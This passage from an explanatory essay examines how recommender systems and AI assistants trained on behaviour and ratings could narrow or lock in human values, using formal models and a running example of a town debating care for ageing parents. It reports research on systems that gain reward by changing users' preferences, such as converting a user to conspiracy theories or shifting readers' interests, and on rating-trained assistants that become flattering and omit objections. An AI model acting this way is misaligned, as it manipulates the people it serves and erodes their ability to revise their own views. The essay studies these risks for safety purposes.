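# Value lock-in and the narrowing of value formation by optimisation systems

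## What value formation, narrowing and lock-in mean

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values dominates and persists because the means of revising it have failed or someone has removed them. Early discussions of it concerned whole civilisations and very advanced AI. A nearer concern is optimisation systems, like feeds and AI assistants, which adjust their outputs to raise a measured score such as clicks or ratings. These systems learn from what people already do, then supply much of what people read and some of the advice they take. If their outputs shape what people do next, and the systems learn from that in turn, the range of values that people hold, meet or could come to hold may shrink long before any values are locked in. This shrinking is called narrowing.

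### Values and how they change

A value is a fairly lasting standard by which a person or group judges what matters. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Someone who prefers a flat near her mother's to a nicer one across the country may be expressing the value that family comes first, or she may just hate moving house. Two people can also rank the same options in the same order for opposite reasons. So a record of choices, which is what machines can count, is only evidence about values, and sometimes poor evidence.

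Value formation is the process by which people acquire, test, revise and drop values. For example, people in a town might disagree about what grown children owe their ageing parents, and get along without settling the question. Some families hold that a child should take a frail parent in. Others think a child who pays for good care has done enough. A smaller group thinks parents chose to have children, so anything a child gives later is a gift.

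People in the town change their minds in ordinary ways. A son who moves his father into the spare room learns over eight months how much work and sacrifice this involves, and may end up believing in the duty more firmly or much less. When his sister points out that the family only ever expected this of daughters, he can find no reason for the difference and drops that part of his view. Many others never have such a conversation and pick up the standard by doing what the neighbours do. The town's values can also change without any resident changing their mind, because the old die and the young formed their views in smaller families with longer-lived parents. Through this generational replacement, a society of stubborn people can still revise its values, provided that the young form theirs under somewhat different influences.

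How a person acquired a value does not settle whether they would stand by it after informed thought. A woman may have copied her view of what children owe their parents from her mother at ten, examined it at fifty knowing the relevant facts, and kept it. Philosophers call this kind of informed approval reflective endorsement.

Now suppose that everyone in the town begins to consult an AI assistant about ageing parents. Most will ask practical questions, such as how to word a message to a brother who refuses to contribute or whether a care home an hour away is too far, rather than what they owe their parents. The answers will still rest on standards, since advice on the message depends on some view of whether the brother is shirking. Such wide use is easy to imagine. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*, a report from OpenAI's developer conference of September 2026, puts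 the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 1.2 billion, though the figure doesn't show how many of them ask questions of this kind.

### How the systems learn from behaviour

A recommender system uses records of past behaviour to choose which items a person sees. The operator logs what each person saw and whether they clicked it, watched it to the end or scrolled past. A statistical model fitted to those logs estimates how a given person will respond to a given item, for example a 7 per cent chance of a click. The system ranks the available items by that estimate, often combined with other scores, and shows the top few. The operator then logs the new responses and updates the model. None of these steps requires anyone to enter a judgement about what is worth reading. A resident who opened a couple of articles about daughters who gave up work to nurse their mothers will see more such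 articles, because people with similar logs opened more of them.

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to increase total clicks over a long period. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that this method scores each click by what the person values at the time, and that the system's earlier choices may have helped to shape those values.

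Developers first train language models, the basis of AI assistants, to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). For each prediction, the training procedure imposes a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model keeps its total penalty low by matching the frequencies in the text. If, in some context, writers follow the phrase "a good daughter" with words about sacrifice four times as often as with words about independence, the best-scoring model gives the two continuations probabilities in that same ratio. The result is a compressed picture of how people wrote, up to the date when the developers stopped gathering text.

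Ratings come next. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better. From their picks the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher values of $r$.

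This last step can make a model give a modest majority's preferred reply almost every time. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the question about the brother. Reply A assumes that siblings share a duty to pay, reply B treats payment as each child's own decision, and 60 raters pick A. The fitted gap $r(A) - r(B)$ is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. A model that only maximised $r$ would always give reply A, but developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the fully tuned one gives A with odds of $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$ to 1. It gives A 60 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$, matching the raters, and about 98 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, although 40 of the 100 raters preferred B.

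Prevailing behaviour becomes the default training target, mainly because it is the signal available in large quantities. Developers can depart from this default, but only by deciding to. They write instructions for raters, and some train their models on written principles, which brings in the judgement of whoever wrote the principles.

The data also contain more than values. Carroll and colleagues stress that reward learning methods pick up biases, moods and passing wants too. Such a method may infer that people want clickbait because they click on it, or that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues see no scalable way to separate these influences from values, so they prefer to say that the methods learn a person's current "cognitive state". In the town, a daughter who has not slept asks at two in the morning whether she may stop visiting, and gives a high rating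 to the reply that says she may. Her rating is sincere, but she might not stand by it by breakfast.

A feedback loop forms when a system learns from behaviour that its own earlier outputs helped to produce. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes such a loop in language models, in which developers treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth, users treat the assistant as an objective third party, and neither side corrects for the other's influence.

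### Anchoring, homogenisation, drift and lock-in

Writers on this subject often conflate anchoring, homogenisation, drift and lock-in. Anchoring and homogenisation are both forms of narrowing. Anchoring holds a person to their own past values, which limits what they could come to value, while homogenisation makes different people more alike, which reduces the variety of values across a population. Drift is change in values that nobody chose and that need not follow reasons, and it can widen the range of values as easily as narrow it. Lock-in requires that one set of values dominate and that no means of revising it remain.

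The terms used in the literature do not follow these distinctions. Carroll and colleagues use "reward lock-in" for one person being "unnaturally kept" with particular wants over the course of an interaction with an AI system. This is anchoring, or close to it, and they distinguish it from society-wide lock-in. They add that the two might overlap if the interactions lasted long enough and the system were pervasive.

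Whether a system anchors or homogenises depends partly on whether it optimises for each user separately or for all users at once. Recommenders do the first, while the language models that Qiu and colleagues examined mostly do the second. They compare the result to an echo chamber, where people keep meeting the opinions they already hold, and say that tailoring an assistant to each user replaces one shared chamber with a small one for each person. The distinction is rough, since a recommender that pushes the same popular items at everyone will homogenise too. Still, it suggests that personalising the town's assistants could protect its variety of views while making each resident's views harder to change.

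The four conditions come apart quite easily:

| What happens in the town | Anchoring | Homogenisation | Drift | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant stores what its user first thought about parents and advises on that basis for twenty years | Yes | No | No | No |
| All assistants give the same advice, and the shared view slides from live-in care to paid care and partly back, with no argument behind either move | No | Yes | Yes | No |
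| The families argue it out, agree that paying is enough, and go on listening to objections | No | Yes | No | No |
| One view governs the rules for elder care and nobody can amend them any more, though half the town objects | No | No | No | Yes |

A survey of opinion in the first town would show as much disagreement as ever, but not that nobody is learning anything. The second town is uniform but changing, so a historian looking back might think it was a lively place. The families who argued their way to agreement show that not every loss of variety is damage. As the last case illustrates, values can dominate through rules and institutions while people still dissent in private, although people tend to picture lock-in as unanimity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord includes among possible lasting dystopias a world that its own people do not want, where the structure of society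 makes it almost impossible for them to coordinate on changing it.

One condition can also make another more likely. If the assistants first lead the town's residents to a shared view and then keep each resident from abandoning it, most of what lock-in requires is in place. The remaining safeguards would include visitors from elsewhere, an obstinate minority, and children who grew up with different advice.

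### Where the term comes from

The term "lock-in" came to this debate from the economics of technology. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies describes two products, A and B, each of which becomes more useful to the next buyer as more people adopt it. Some buyers lean towards A and others towards B, and they arrive in random order. While sales are roughly level, each buys the product they lean towards. Suppose buyers who lean towards B value it at $d$ more than A, before counting other adopters, and gain $s$ from each earlier adopter of the product they choose. Once A's lead exceeds $d/s$, these buyers do better with A. From then on both groups buy A, and its lead keeps growing. The chance order in which early buyers arrive therefore decides which product wins, and the winner may be the worse one.

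The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of lock-in, but it is a shaky one because critics deny that anyone has proved the layout inferior. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in experimentally in 2009 and found no case of buyers staying with the worse product. Even so, the mechanism applies to values more readily than one might expect. Where nearly every family takes in its elderly parents, nobody opens a care home, so a son or daughter who would rather pay for care has none to buy. Each family that follows the custom makes it harder for the next to choose differently.

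Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied the term "value-lock" to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They meant that technology which relies on a language model fixes older, less inclusive understandings in place, because the training text does not change while social movements keep changing how people speak and think. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues for keeping values open to change, defines value lock-in as an event after which a single value system, or a set of them, persists for an extremely long time. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs reaches "a dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives become marginal or disappear.

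These accounts of lock-in involve very different lengths of time. Arthur's lock-in lasts while the advantage of joining the larger group outweighs the appeal of any rival, so a sufficiently better newcomer can end it. Value-lock in Bender's sense could end when developers retrain the model on newer text, which is expensive but would hardly take centuries. MacAskill is thinking of the long-term future of civilisation. Qiu and colleagues describe lock-in as "persistent" in their general definition but "irreversible" in their formal model.

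These accounts also differ on whether lock-in has to be bad. For Bender and her co-authors it does, because they describe the older understandings as less inclusive. Arthur's winning technology may be the best available, and MacAskill's definition covers both good and terrible value systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* also defines lock-in neutrally, but it predicts convergence on false beliefs, and in its model people estimate a quantity that has a true value. Where no objective truth is available, the paper refers instead to convergence on harmful beliefs, such as racism. The town's question of what children owe their parents may or may not have a true answer, and a result about false beliefs applies to it only if it does.

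If lock-in is defined as the loss of the means of revision, neither dispute has to be settled in advance. A society could lock in a good value, and a bad value could prevail for a century without being locked in, as long as its critics could still speak and had some prospect of winning. How long a locked-in value lasts is then an empirical question, and the answer depends on what disabled the means of revision and whether anyone can restore them.

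## How a system that learns from behaviour can narrow one person's values

An optimisation system could give a person roughly what she seems to want at every step while cutting off the ordinary ways she revises her values, such as meeting an unfamiliar way of living or an objection she can't answer. Writers have proposed several independent mechanisms by which this might happen, so refuting one would not refute the others.

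### Past choices crowd out the alternatives

Suppose a woman whose father has just had a stroke starts reading about what other families did. Some articles describe people who took a parent in, and others describe people who paid for care and kept their jobs. She has no settled view. Her feed works like an urn that starts with one red ball for home care and one blue ball for paid care. The system draws a ball at random and shows her an article of that kind. After she reads it, the system returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. If $x$ is the share of red balls in the urn, the chance that her next article is about home care is $\pi(x) = x$.

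If the first draw is red, the chance of another red is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. After ten draws, or ten articles, every count of reds from zero to ten is equally likely, so a split of nine to one or worse has a chance of 4 in 11, about 36 per cent. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce such a split about 2 per cent of the time. As balls accumulate, each new one changes the red share less, and the share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* treats this model, the Pólya urn, as a case where the system reliably approaches a limit that the rule does not determine in advance.

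An urn-like process is also hard to detect afterwards. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that a Pólya urn started with one ball of each colour produces sequences with exactly the same probabilities as a process in which chance fixes a taste once at the start and every later choice follows it. So if 80 per cent of the woman's reading a year later is about home care, no one can tell from her log whether she already had that leaning or the feed produced it.

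Proportional reinforcement is the mild case. Suppose the system favours the commoner colour more than proportionally, say by the squares of the shares:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

After one red draw, the chance that the next is also red is 4/5. If red keeps being drawn, the chance rises to 9/10 and then 16/17. There is a 54 per cent chance that the woman never sees a second kind of article, and in the long run one kind is certain to take over. The survey calls this outcome "random monopoly" and finds that it occurs for any power above 1.

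The squares can come from a reader's own selectivity. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) describes a reader who accepts a recommended red book with a probability equal to the share of red books already on his shelf, and a blue one with a probability equal to the blue share. If the recommender also offers books in proportion to those shares, the two effects multiply, and the next book he accepts is red with the squared probability above. A perfectly proportional feed can therefore end with one colour taking over. Ranking also favours the leading colour, because a feed that shows only the top few items gives it more than its share.

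The usual remedy is exploration, in which the system ignores the record and picks at random in a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of showings. In the proportional urn this gives $\pi(x) = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon/2$, and the red share eventually returns to one half, however small $\varepsilon$ is. But the return is slow. Franchini's formula for urns of this type implies that the gap from one half shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\varepsilon}$, where $n$ is the number of showings. With 10 per cent exploration, the number of showings must grow 1,024-fold ($2^{10}$) to halve the gap. If the woman's feed is lopsided after 100 articles, it will be half as lopsided after about 102,400, which takes more than five years at fifty articles a day.

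With squared reinforcement, exploration does less. The share then settles at

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 2\varepsilon}\right),$$

which for 10 per cent exploration is a split of about 95 to 5. The even split becomes stable only once random picks make up half of everything shown. Exploration prevents complete takeover, since each kind of article always keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the showings, but a large majority can last indefinitely. Franchini reports a similar pattern for customers who ask three earlier buyers and follow the majority with probability $p$. Above $p = 5/6$ one product holds a lasting lead (about 85 to 15 at $p = 0.9$) and a minority of buyers survives.

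### From what she reads to what she values

The urn counts articles, but a person can read a great deal about home care without coming to believe in it. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), an early model of one user and two options, adds an opinion that responds to recommendations. The less the system explores, the more it favours whichever option drew more interest, and the further the user's average opinion moves from where unbiased recommendations would have left it. If the user's initial prejudice is strong, most recommendations can only end up favouring her side, whereas if it is weak, they can end up favouring either side.

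People's preferences seem to be movable in much this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology on how preferences form, including experiments in which people who had just chosen between two options then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Later research found that this happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. That is the position of the woman whose father has just fallen ill, but probably not of her aunt, who nursed two parents and has held firm views on the matter for thirty years. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish momentary wants and practical goals from identities and abstract values, and describe values as relatively persistent. A feed acts most directly on momentary wants, so for it to narrow a person's values, its influence on those wants would have to build up until it changed the values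 too.

Some models suggest that exploration can't stop the build-up. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled the strength of a person's interest in each item. They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, this interest becomes extreme for any item the system keeps showing indefinitely. Random exploration usually slows the process, but even a feed that picks everything at random eventually has the same result. Exploration can also speed up the process by finding the items that strengthen the person's interest fastest. In their simulations, a system served five items at a time, and under every method except random choice, both the items served and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) likewise found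 that added noise did not prevent the loop under several selection methods, although occasional restarts of the person's interests did limit it.

The proof that interest goes to an extreme and stays there assumes that someone already very interested in a thing will, on average, become more so. This assumption fails for anyone who tires of a subject, as most people do with most subjects. Jiang and colleagues also propose a remedy: adding new items quickly enough that no item has to appear more than a limited number of times. News feeds already add new items constantly, but the "items" in this model can also be categories. If the woman's interest attaches to the theme of filial sacrifice, adding new articles on that theme makes no difference.

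### Predictable people raise the score

Operators often judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. If the woman opens home-care and paid-care articles equally often and in no pattern, the best predictor is right half the time. If she opens home-care articles 95 times in 100, a predictor that always guesses home care is right 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy can therefore rise because the model improved or because her reading narrowed, and operators can't tell which from the score alone.

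Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, worked out when a training procedure would lead a system to raise its score by changing its users. They say a system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour would raise its measured score, and they call the incentive hidden when the system behaves as though that gain did not exist. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the next click normally gets no credit for making later clicks easier to predict, so its incentive to change its readers stays hidden.

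In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, which involves no readers, the system must guess two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is always zero. But whenever its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number stops varying on the next round, so a bad guess now makes a later guess easy. With ordinary training, the system passed the test by settling near zero. The researchers then added an outer loop of a kind that engineers use for tuning, in which many copies of the system learn side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. With large populations, this loop often selected systems that made the bad guess as if to make the next round easier, although nobody had changed the scoring rule. In a related test with no outer loop, a common learning method failed in three of five runs, even though it was set to maximise only the present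 reward.

They also built a toy news site. Each time an article on a topic appears at the top of the page, the user's interest in that topic grows, and users who dislike what they see visit less. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop caused extra drift only in those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that weaker systems could not learn to benefit from changing users' interests.

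Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the site. The experiment therefore shows what some training procedures do when people can be influenced, but does not measure how easily people are influenced. Part of the shift also came from users leaving, which narrowed the audience without changing anyone's values. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

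As a remedy, they rotated the learning systems among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but failed on the news site. They also distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep people as they are, a difference designers could easily miss. The first is often preferable, because good arguments and evidence should continue to change minds.

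### The system can change the standard that judges it

Carroll and colleagues put the problem in a more general form. The standard model for training by reward is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$, and a fixed function $R(s, a, s')$ scores the step. Training looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. In their "dynamic reward" version, the score comes from $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's current cognitive state, and the transition rule is

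$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

An action now changes the world and may also change the person who evaluates it.

In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. By his original standard, each exposure is worth −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standard each further exposure is worth +100. If the system leaves him alone, he reverts. Suppose the system scores each step by the standard Bob holds at that step, and doing nothing at the start is worth zero. Constant exposure over $H$ steps then earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, which is positive from the third step on. Recommenders trained on total clicks have roughly this objective, so their highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

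One fix is to score everything by the standard Bob had at the beginning, but this leads to reward lock-in. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he drifts back to his old self by chance, the policy is to convert him again over his objections. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because a locked-in Bob will sincerely ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorsed at the start. If the client endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought that he would eventually question, the chatbot may encourage them.

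A person may abandon the starting standard even if the assistant keeps using it. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he has not pursued it. An assistant that judges by that ambition should push him into poetry. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant still judges by the old ambition and keeps encouraging him.

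Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Standard used to score each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that moment | Rewards moving people towards standards that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before any influence |
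| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Reward lock-in, and sometimes influence away from the starting standard |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at that moment, but only for policies that leave the natural course of change intact | Often leaves nothing to do |
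| Myopic reward | The standard at that moment, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could reach | Often leaves nothing to do |

The length of time over which a system adds up its score matters too, but no length is safe. Carroll and colleagues studied cases with two possible standards and an irreversible change between them. They proved that if the changed person would give a higher average score in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that adds up real-time scores over a long enough period does best by making the change. But a system that uses a short period won't learn to avoid clickbait, which earns a high score now and loses the user's trust later.

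ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is their cautious proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if its expected total score is at least as high as that of doing nothing, by every standard the person could come to hold:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Doing nothing always passes, because putting $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ on both sides gives an equality. Among the policies that pass, the objective selects one that no other passing policy can improve on by one standard without doing worse by another. It therefore rules out doing nothing whenever some helpful action offends none of the person's possible selves. In Bob's case every action offends one of them, so only doing nothing passes.

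The criterion protects people from influence by letting any of their possible selves veto it, even deluded ones. A tutor who changes how a student sees the world would need the consent of every person the student might have become. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback, and say that where nothing is unambiguously good, developers might ask whether to build the system at all. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a news feed, which has to show articles in some order.

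These proofs use very small examples to show that each objective can fail, and they don't measure how often it would fail in practice. The objectives can fail even when the designer knows every standard a person could hold and how each action would change it, so better data alone will not remove the difficulty for real developers, who know far less. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, and accounts of legitimate influence are attempts to explain how.

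### A simple measure replaces the value

Unlike the mechanisms so far, which don't require the person to know how the system scores her, value capture depends on her seeing a measure. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives three conditions for it. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent's surroundings present an explicit version of some value, typically simplified or turned into a number. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life. Nguyen describes a couple on a long-planned European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners with friends when their step counters showed they were behind.

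Suppose the woman with the sick father installs an app that counts her visits and shows her current streak. She wants to be a good daughter, which for her means several things she could not easily list, such as making him less lonely and not coming to resent him. The app counts a ten-minute visit the same as an afternoon spent talking about her late mother. It has captured her values if she starts to arrange her week around the streak, but not if she decides the count misses the point and ignores it.

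Nguyen distinguishes this kind of capture from the sensible use of a proxy, where a person picks a simple target and checks now and then that it still serves the larger aim. He also describes "application capture", in which people describe their values as they always did but use the measure to determine what counts as fulfilling them. This form would be hard to detect, because a survey that covered only values would miss the change. The woman might tell an interviewer that kindness to her father matters most, and mean it, but decide what to do on a given day according to her streak.

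His best evidence concerns the ranking of American law schools. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, before a magazine began publishing a ranking, applicants visited schools, talked to people and read about each school's mission, so they had to consider what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, the ranking dominated most applicants' choices. Some were being practical, since employers look at rankings too, but Espeland and Sauder concluded that most cared about the ranking directly.

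Nguyen doesn't claim that capture is always wrong, and he accepts that people often choose it knowingly. He thinks the harm is that it replaces the way people adjust their own values. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people improve their values by living under them for a while and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. His own example is rock climbing, which made him miserable while he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and restored him once he looked for elegant climbs instead. A standard measure is hard to adjust in this way because much of its appeal is that it is the same for everyone. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview about his 2026 book *The Score*, in which he again describes capture as something that can happen to people whose values are still developing.

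Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, extends the argument to AI. She takes from Nguyen the point that even a measure that fits a value well today may keep that value from developing, because people who work towards a number may stop asking what they care about. She thinks training on past data makes this worse, since the data record what people expressed under conditions that may no longer hold. She adds that optimisation treats more as better, while many values have a right amount. For example, courage is a fitting response to danger, so taking the most risk would not make someone the bravest.

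Schmer-Galunder says that when AI systems optimise a number, the result is value capture "operating at machine speed and civilizational scale". This treats a system optimising a measure and a person adopting it as one event, but they can occur separately. A system can optimise for clicks for years without any reader coming to care about clicks, and capture in Nguyen's sense occurs only when the person adopts the measure. Displaying the measure links the two. Counts of likes, streaks and scores show users the operator's measure, or something close to it, whereas a predicted click rate that stays on the server can shape what users see but can't become their goal. Schmer-Galunder's paper is a conceptual review and doesn't test how often people adopt the measures they see.

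### Agreement removes occasions for doubt

AI assistants usually don't show users a score, but they may still narrow users' values by being agreeable. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training assistants on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so training rewards whatever in the reply wins them over, whether that is a more useful answer, flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts. Training can also turn a modest majority preference among raters into a nearly constant habit, so if raters even slightly prefer replies that take their side, the assistant can end up siding with users almost every time.

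Flattery can leave out the objection that might have changed someone's mind, even if it doesn't push them towards a new view. Kanwal and Tran cite the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of learning, in which people reorganise their understanding of a situation when it violates their expectations. An assistant that always confirms its user's expectations gives them little chance to learn in this way. The son who believes that daughters should do the nursing asks for help with a message to his sister. The assistant words it graciously and praises his concern for the family, whereas a friend might have asked why his sister has to do the nursing.

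Replacing even some of his conversations with an assistant could matter. Suppose he talks over family matters twice a month and one conversation in ten seriously challenges his view, so that he meets a challenge about every five months. If he moves four-fifths of those conversations to an assistant that never objects, the interval grows to about twenty-five months, though he may feel that he is discussing the matter more thoroughly than ever. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an assistant could make someone much slower to revise a value without persuading him of anything. Carroll and colleagues offer final reward as a way to understand flattery that other researchers had already documented. Experiments are needed to find out whether this kind of agreement hardens people's values.

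### When personalisation widens interests

Each of these mechanisms can also do good. A feed can show the woman arrangements she didn't know about, such as paying a cousin to move in. A metric can get someone started on a pursuit that they later come to understand in their own way, much as a friend taught Nguyen to hear jazz and then, he suspects, hoped he would stop hearing it exactly as she did. An assistant can put the other side's case late at night, when no friend is available. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite studies of online news that found no filter bubble, and a study of Facebook that found people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm. If people do the narrowing themselves, a good recommender might help correct it.

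Whether such a system narrows a person's values depends largely on its design, including how it explores. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) presents bandit algorithms, which try uncertain options to learn about them, as a way to break the feedback loop with "guided" exploration. But in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, two standard bandit algorithms narrowed to five items, as the other algorithms did. A bandit explores to learn what a person responds to, and explores each item less as its estimate for that item becomes more certain. This helps it find existing tastes quickly, but widening them would require it to keep exploring after it is confident and to offer items that differ in theme as well as title. It would also help if old records expired, so that what someone clicked in the month of a stroke did not count forever.

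The operator's measure of success matters as much, because it determines whether the operator will accept the losses from that exploration. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a feed that occasionally recommends content at odds with the user's opinion, to reduce polarisation. The model assumes that people engage more with content closer to their own opinion, so every such item reduces engagement somewhat. If that is right, an operator whose revenue depends on engagement will explore less than its users might want on reflection. The assumption may fail over longer periods, since people leave feeds that bore them. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube looked into longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the same reasoning could favour variety.

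Whether an assistant narrows a person's values depends heavily on what its developers ask raters to reward and when they ask. A user may rate a good objection poorly on the evening he reads it and higher a month later, after he has spoken to his sister. Delaying the ratings would make training less likely to remove such objections, but it would also give more weight to judgements that the assistant had a month to influence.

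## How feedback loops can narrow the values of a population

If one resident's feed draws her towards home care and another's draws him towards paid care, the town stays as varied as before. A population's values narrow only if something connects its members, such as conversation, an assistant they all consult, or a set of principles behind many assistants. Researchers have built formal models of how these connections affect a population over time, but several of their conclusions depend on assumptions that suit beliefs about facts better than values.

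### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 residents and one assistant are trying to estimate $\mu$, the true number of hours a week it takes to look after a frail parent at home. In the model that Qiu and colleagues built, every participant, including the assistant, measures $\mu$ again in each round. The measurements are right on average but noisy. Each participant averages their own measurements to get a private estimate $\hat\mu$, whose precision $p$ (one divided by its variance) grows steadily with the number of rounds. They then combine this estimate with what they hear from others to form an aggregate belief $\hat\nu$, whose precision $q$ measures how sure they are of it.

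Residents tell the assistant their aggregate beliefs, and the assistant tells all of them its own. They don't talk to each other. Two numbers describe trust: the assistant multiplies the precision each resident claims by $\lambda_1$, and each resident multiplies the precision the assistant claims by $\lambda_2$. A trust of 1 takes the claim at face value, and a trust of 0.1 treats it as a tenth as precise. For resident $i$ and assistant $A$, the update rule is

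$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q_{A,t}, \qquad q_{A,t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_1 \sum_i q_{i,t},$$

and the beliefs combine in proportion to these precisions:

$$q_{i,t+1}\,\hat\nu_{i,t+1} = p_{t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \lambda_2\, q_{A,t}\,\hat\nu_{A,t}.$$

The assistant does the same with the residents' beliefs. This would be correct if the sources were independent, but the assistant's belief already includes what the resident told it earlier, so she counts her own evidence again when it comes back to her. She then reports her inflated certainty to the assistant, which passes it on to everybody.

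With $N$ participants, each round trip from the assistant to the $N-1$ residents and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the levels of trust in each direction. If this factor is below 1, the repeated evidence fades with each trip. Every old measurement ends up with the same finite weight, mistakes average out, and everyone approaches the truth. If the factor is above 1, the repeated evidence gains weight with each trip. With $N = 101$, the factor equals 1 when trust is 0.1 in each direction, since $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. At exactly 1, people still reach the truth but become overconfident.

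If both trusts rise slightly, to 0.11, a round trip, which takes two rounds, multiplies old evidence by 1.21, or about 1.1 per round. Each round's measurements therefore permanently carry about 10 per cent more weight than the next round's. The first ten rounds supply about 61 per cent of the total weight, however long the town goes on measuring. The precision added by new measurements grows only in proportion to time, while the precision added by echoes grows exponentially, so later evidence never corrects early errors.

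The theorem concerns the aggregate belief $\hat\nu$, which has no chance of converging to the truth $\mu$ above the threshold. The proof defines the error as the distance between $\hat\nu$ and $\mu$. The printed theorem instead refers to the private estimate $\hat\mu$, which can't be right because $\hat\mu$ is an average of independent, unbiased measurements and always converges to the truth.

The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the final belief is, only that the chance of ending exactly at the truth is zero. With trust at 0.11, the update rule implies a typical final error of about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. If one person's estimate for one week is usually off by ten hours, the town locks in an answer that is off by about a quarter of an hour. The error is small because the independent mistakes of a hundred people mostly cancel, even in the early rounds. If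 the early mistakes were all in the same direction, as they might be if everyone started in an easy week, the final error would be much larger. For example, if the first ten rounds were all ten hours too low and the later ones were right on average, the town would end up about six hours too low.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, and they extend the result to trust that varies between people and changes slowly. But they note that people trust large groups less, so a bigger population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. Whether it does depends largely on whether the assistant adds up its users' certainty or averages it. If it gives each of 100 residents a weight of 1/100, the product reduces to $\lambda_2$, and lock-in requires residents to treat the assistant as more reliable than it claims to be. A reward model fitted to ratings behaves like an average,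 because a reply preferred by 600 of 1,000 raters gets the same score advantage as one preferred by 60 of 100. Qiu and colleagues also mention other forces that could work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that assistants acquire without copying people.

### A simulation in words

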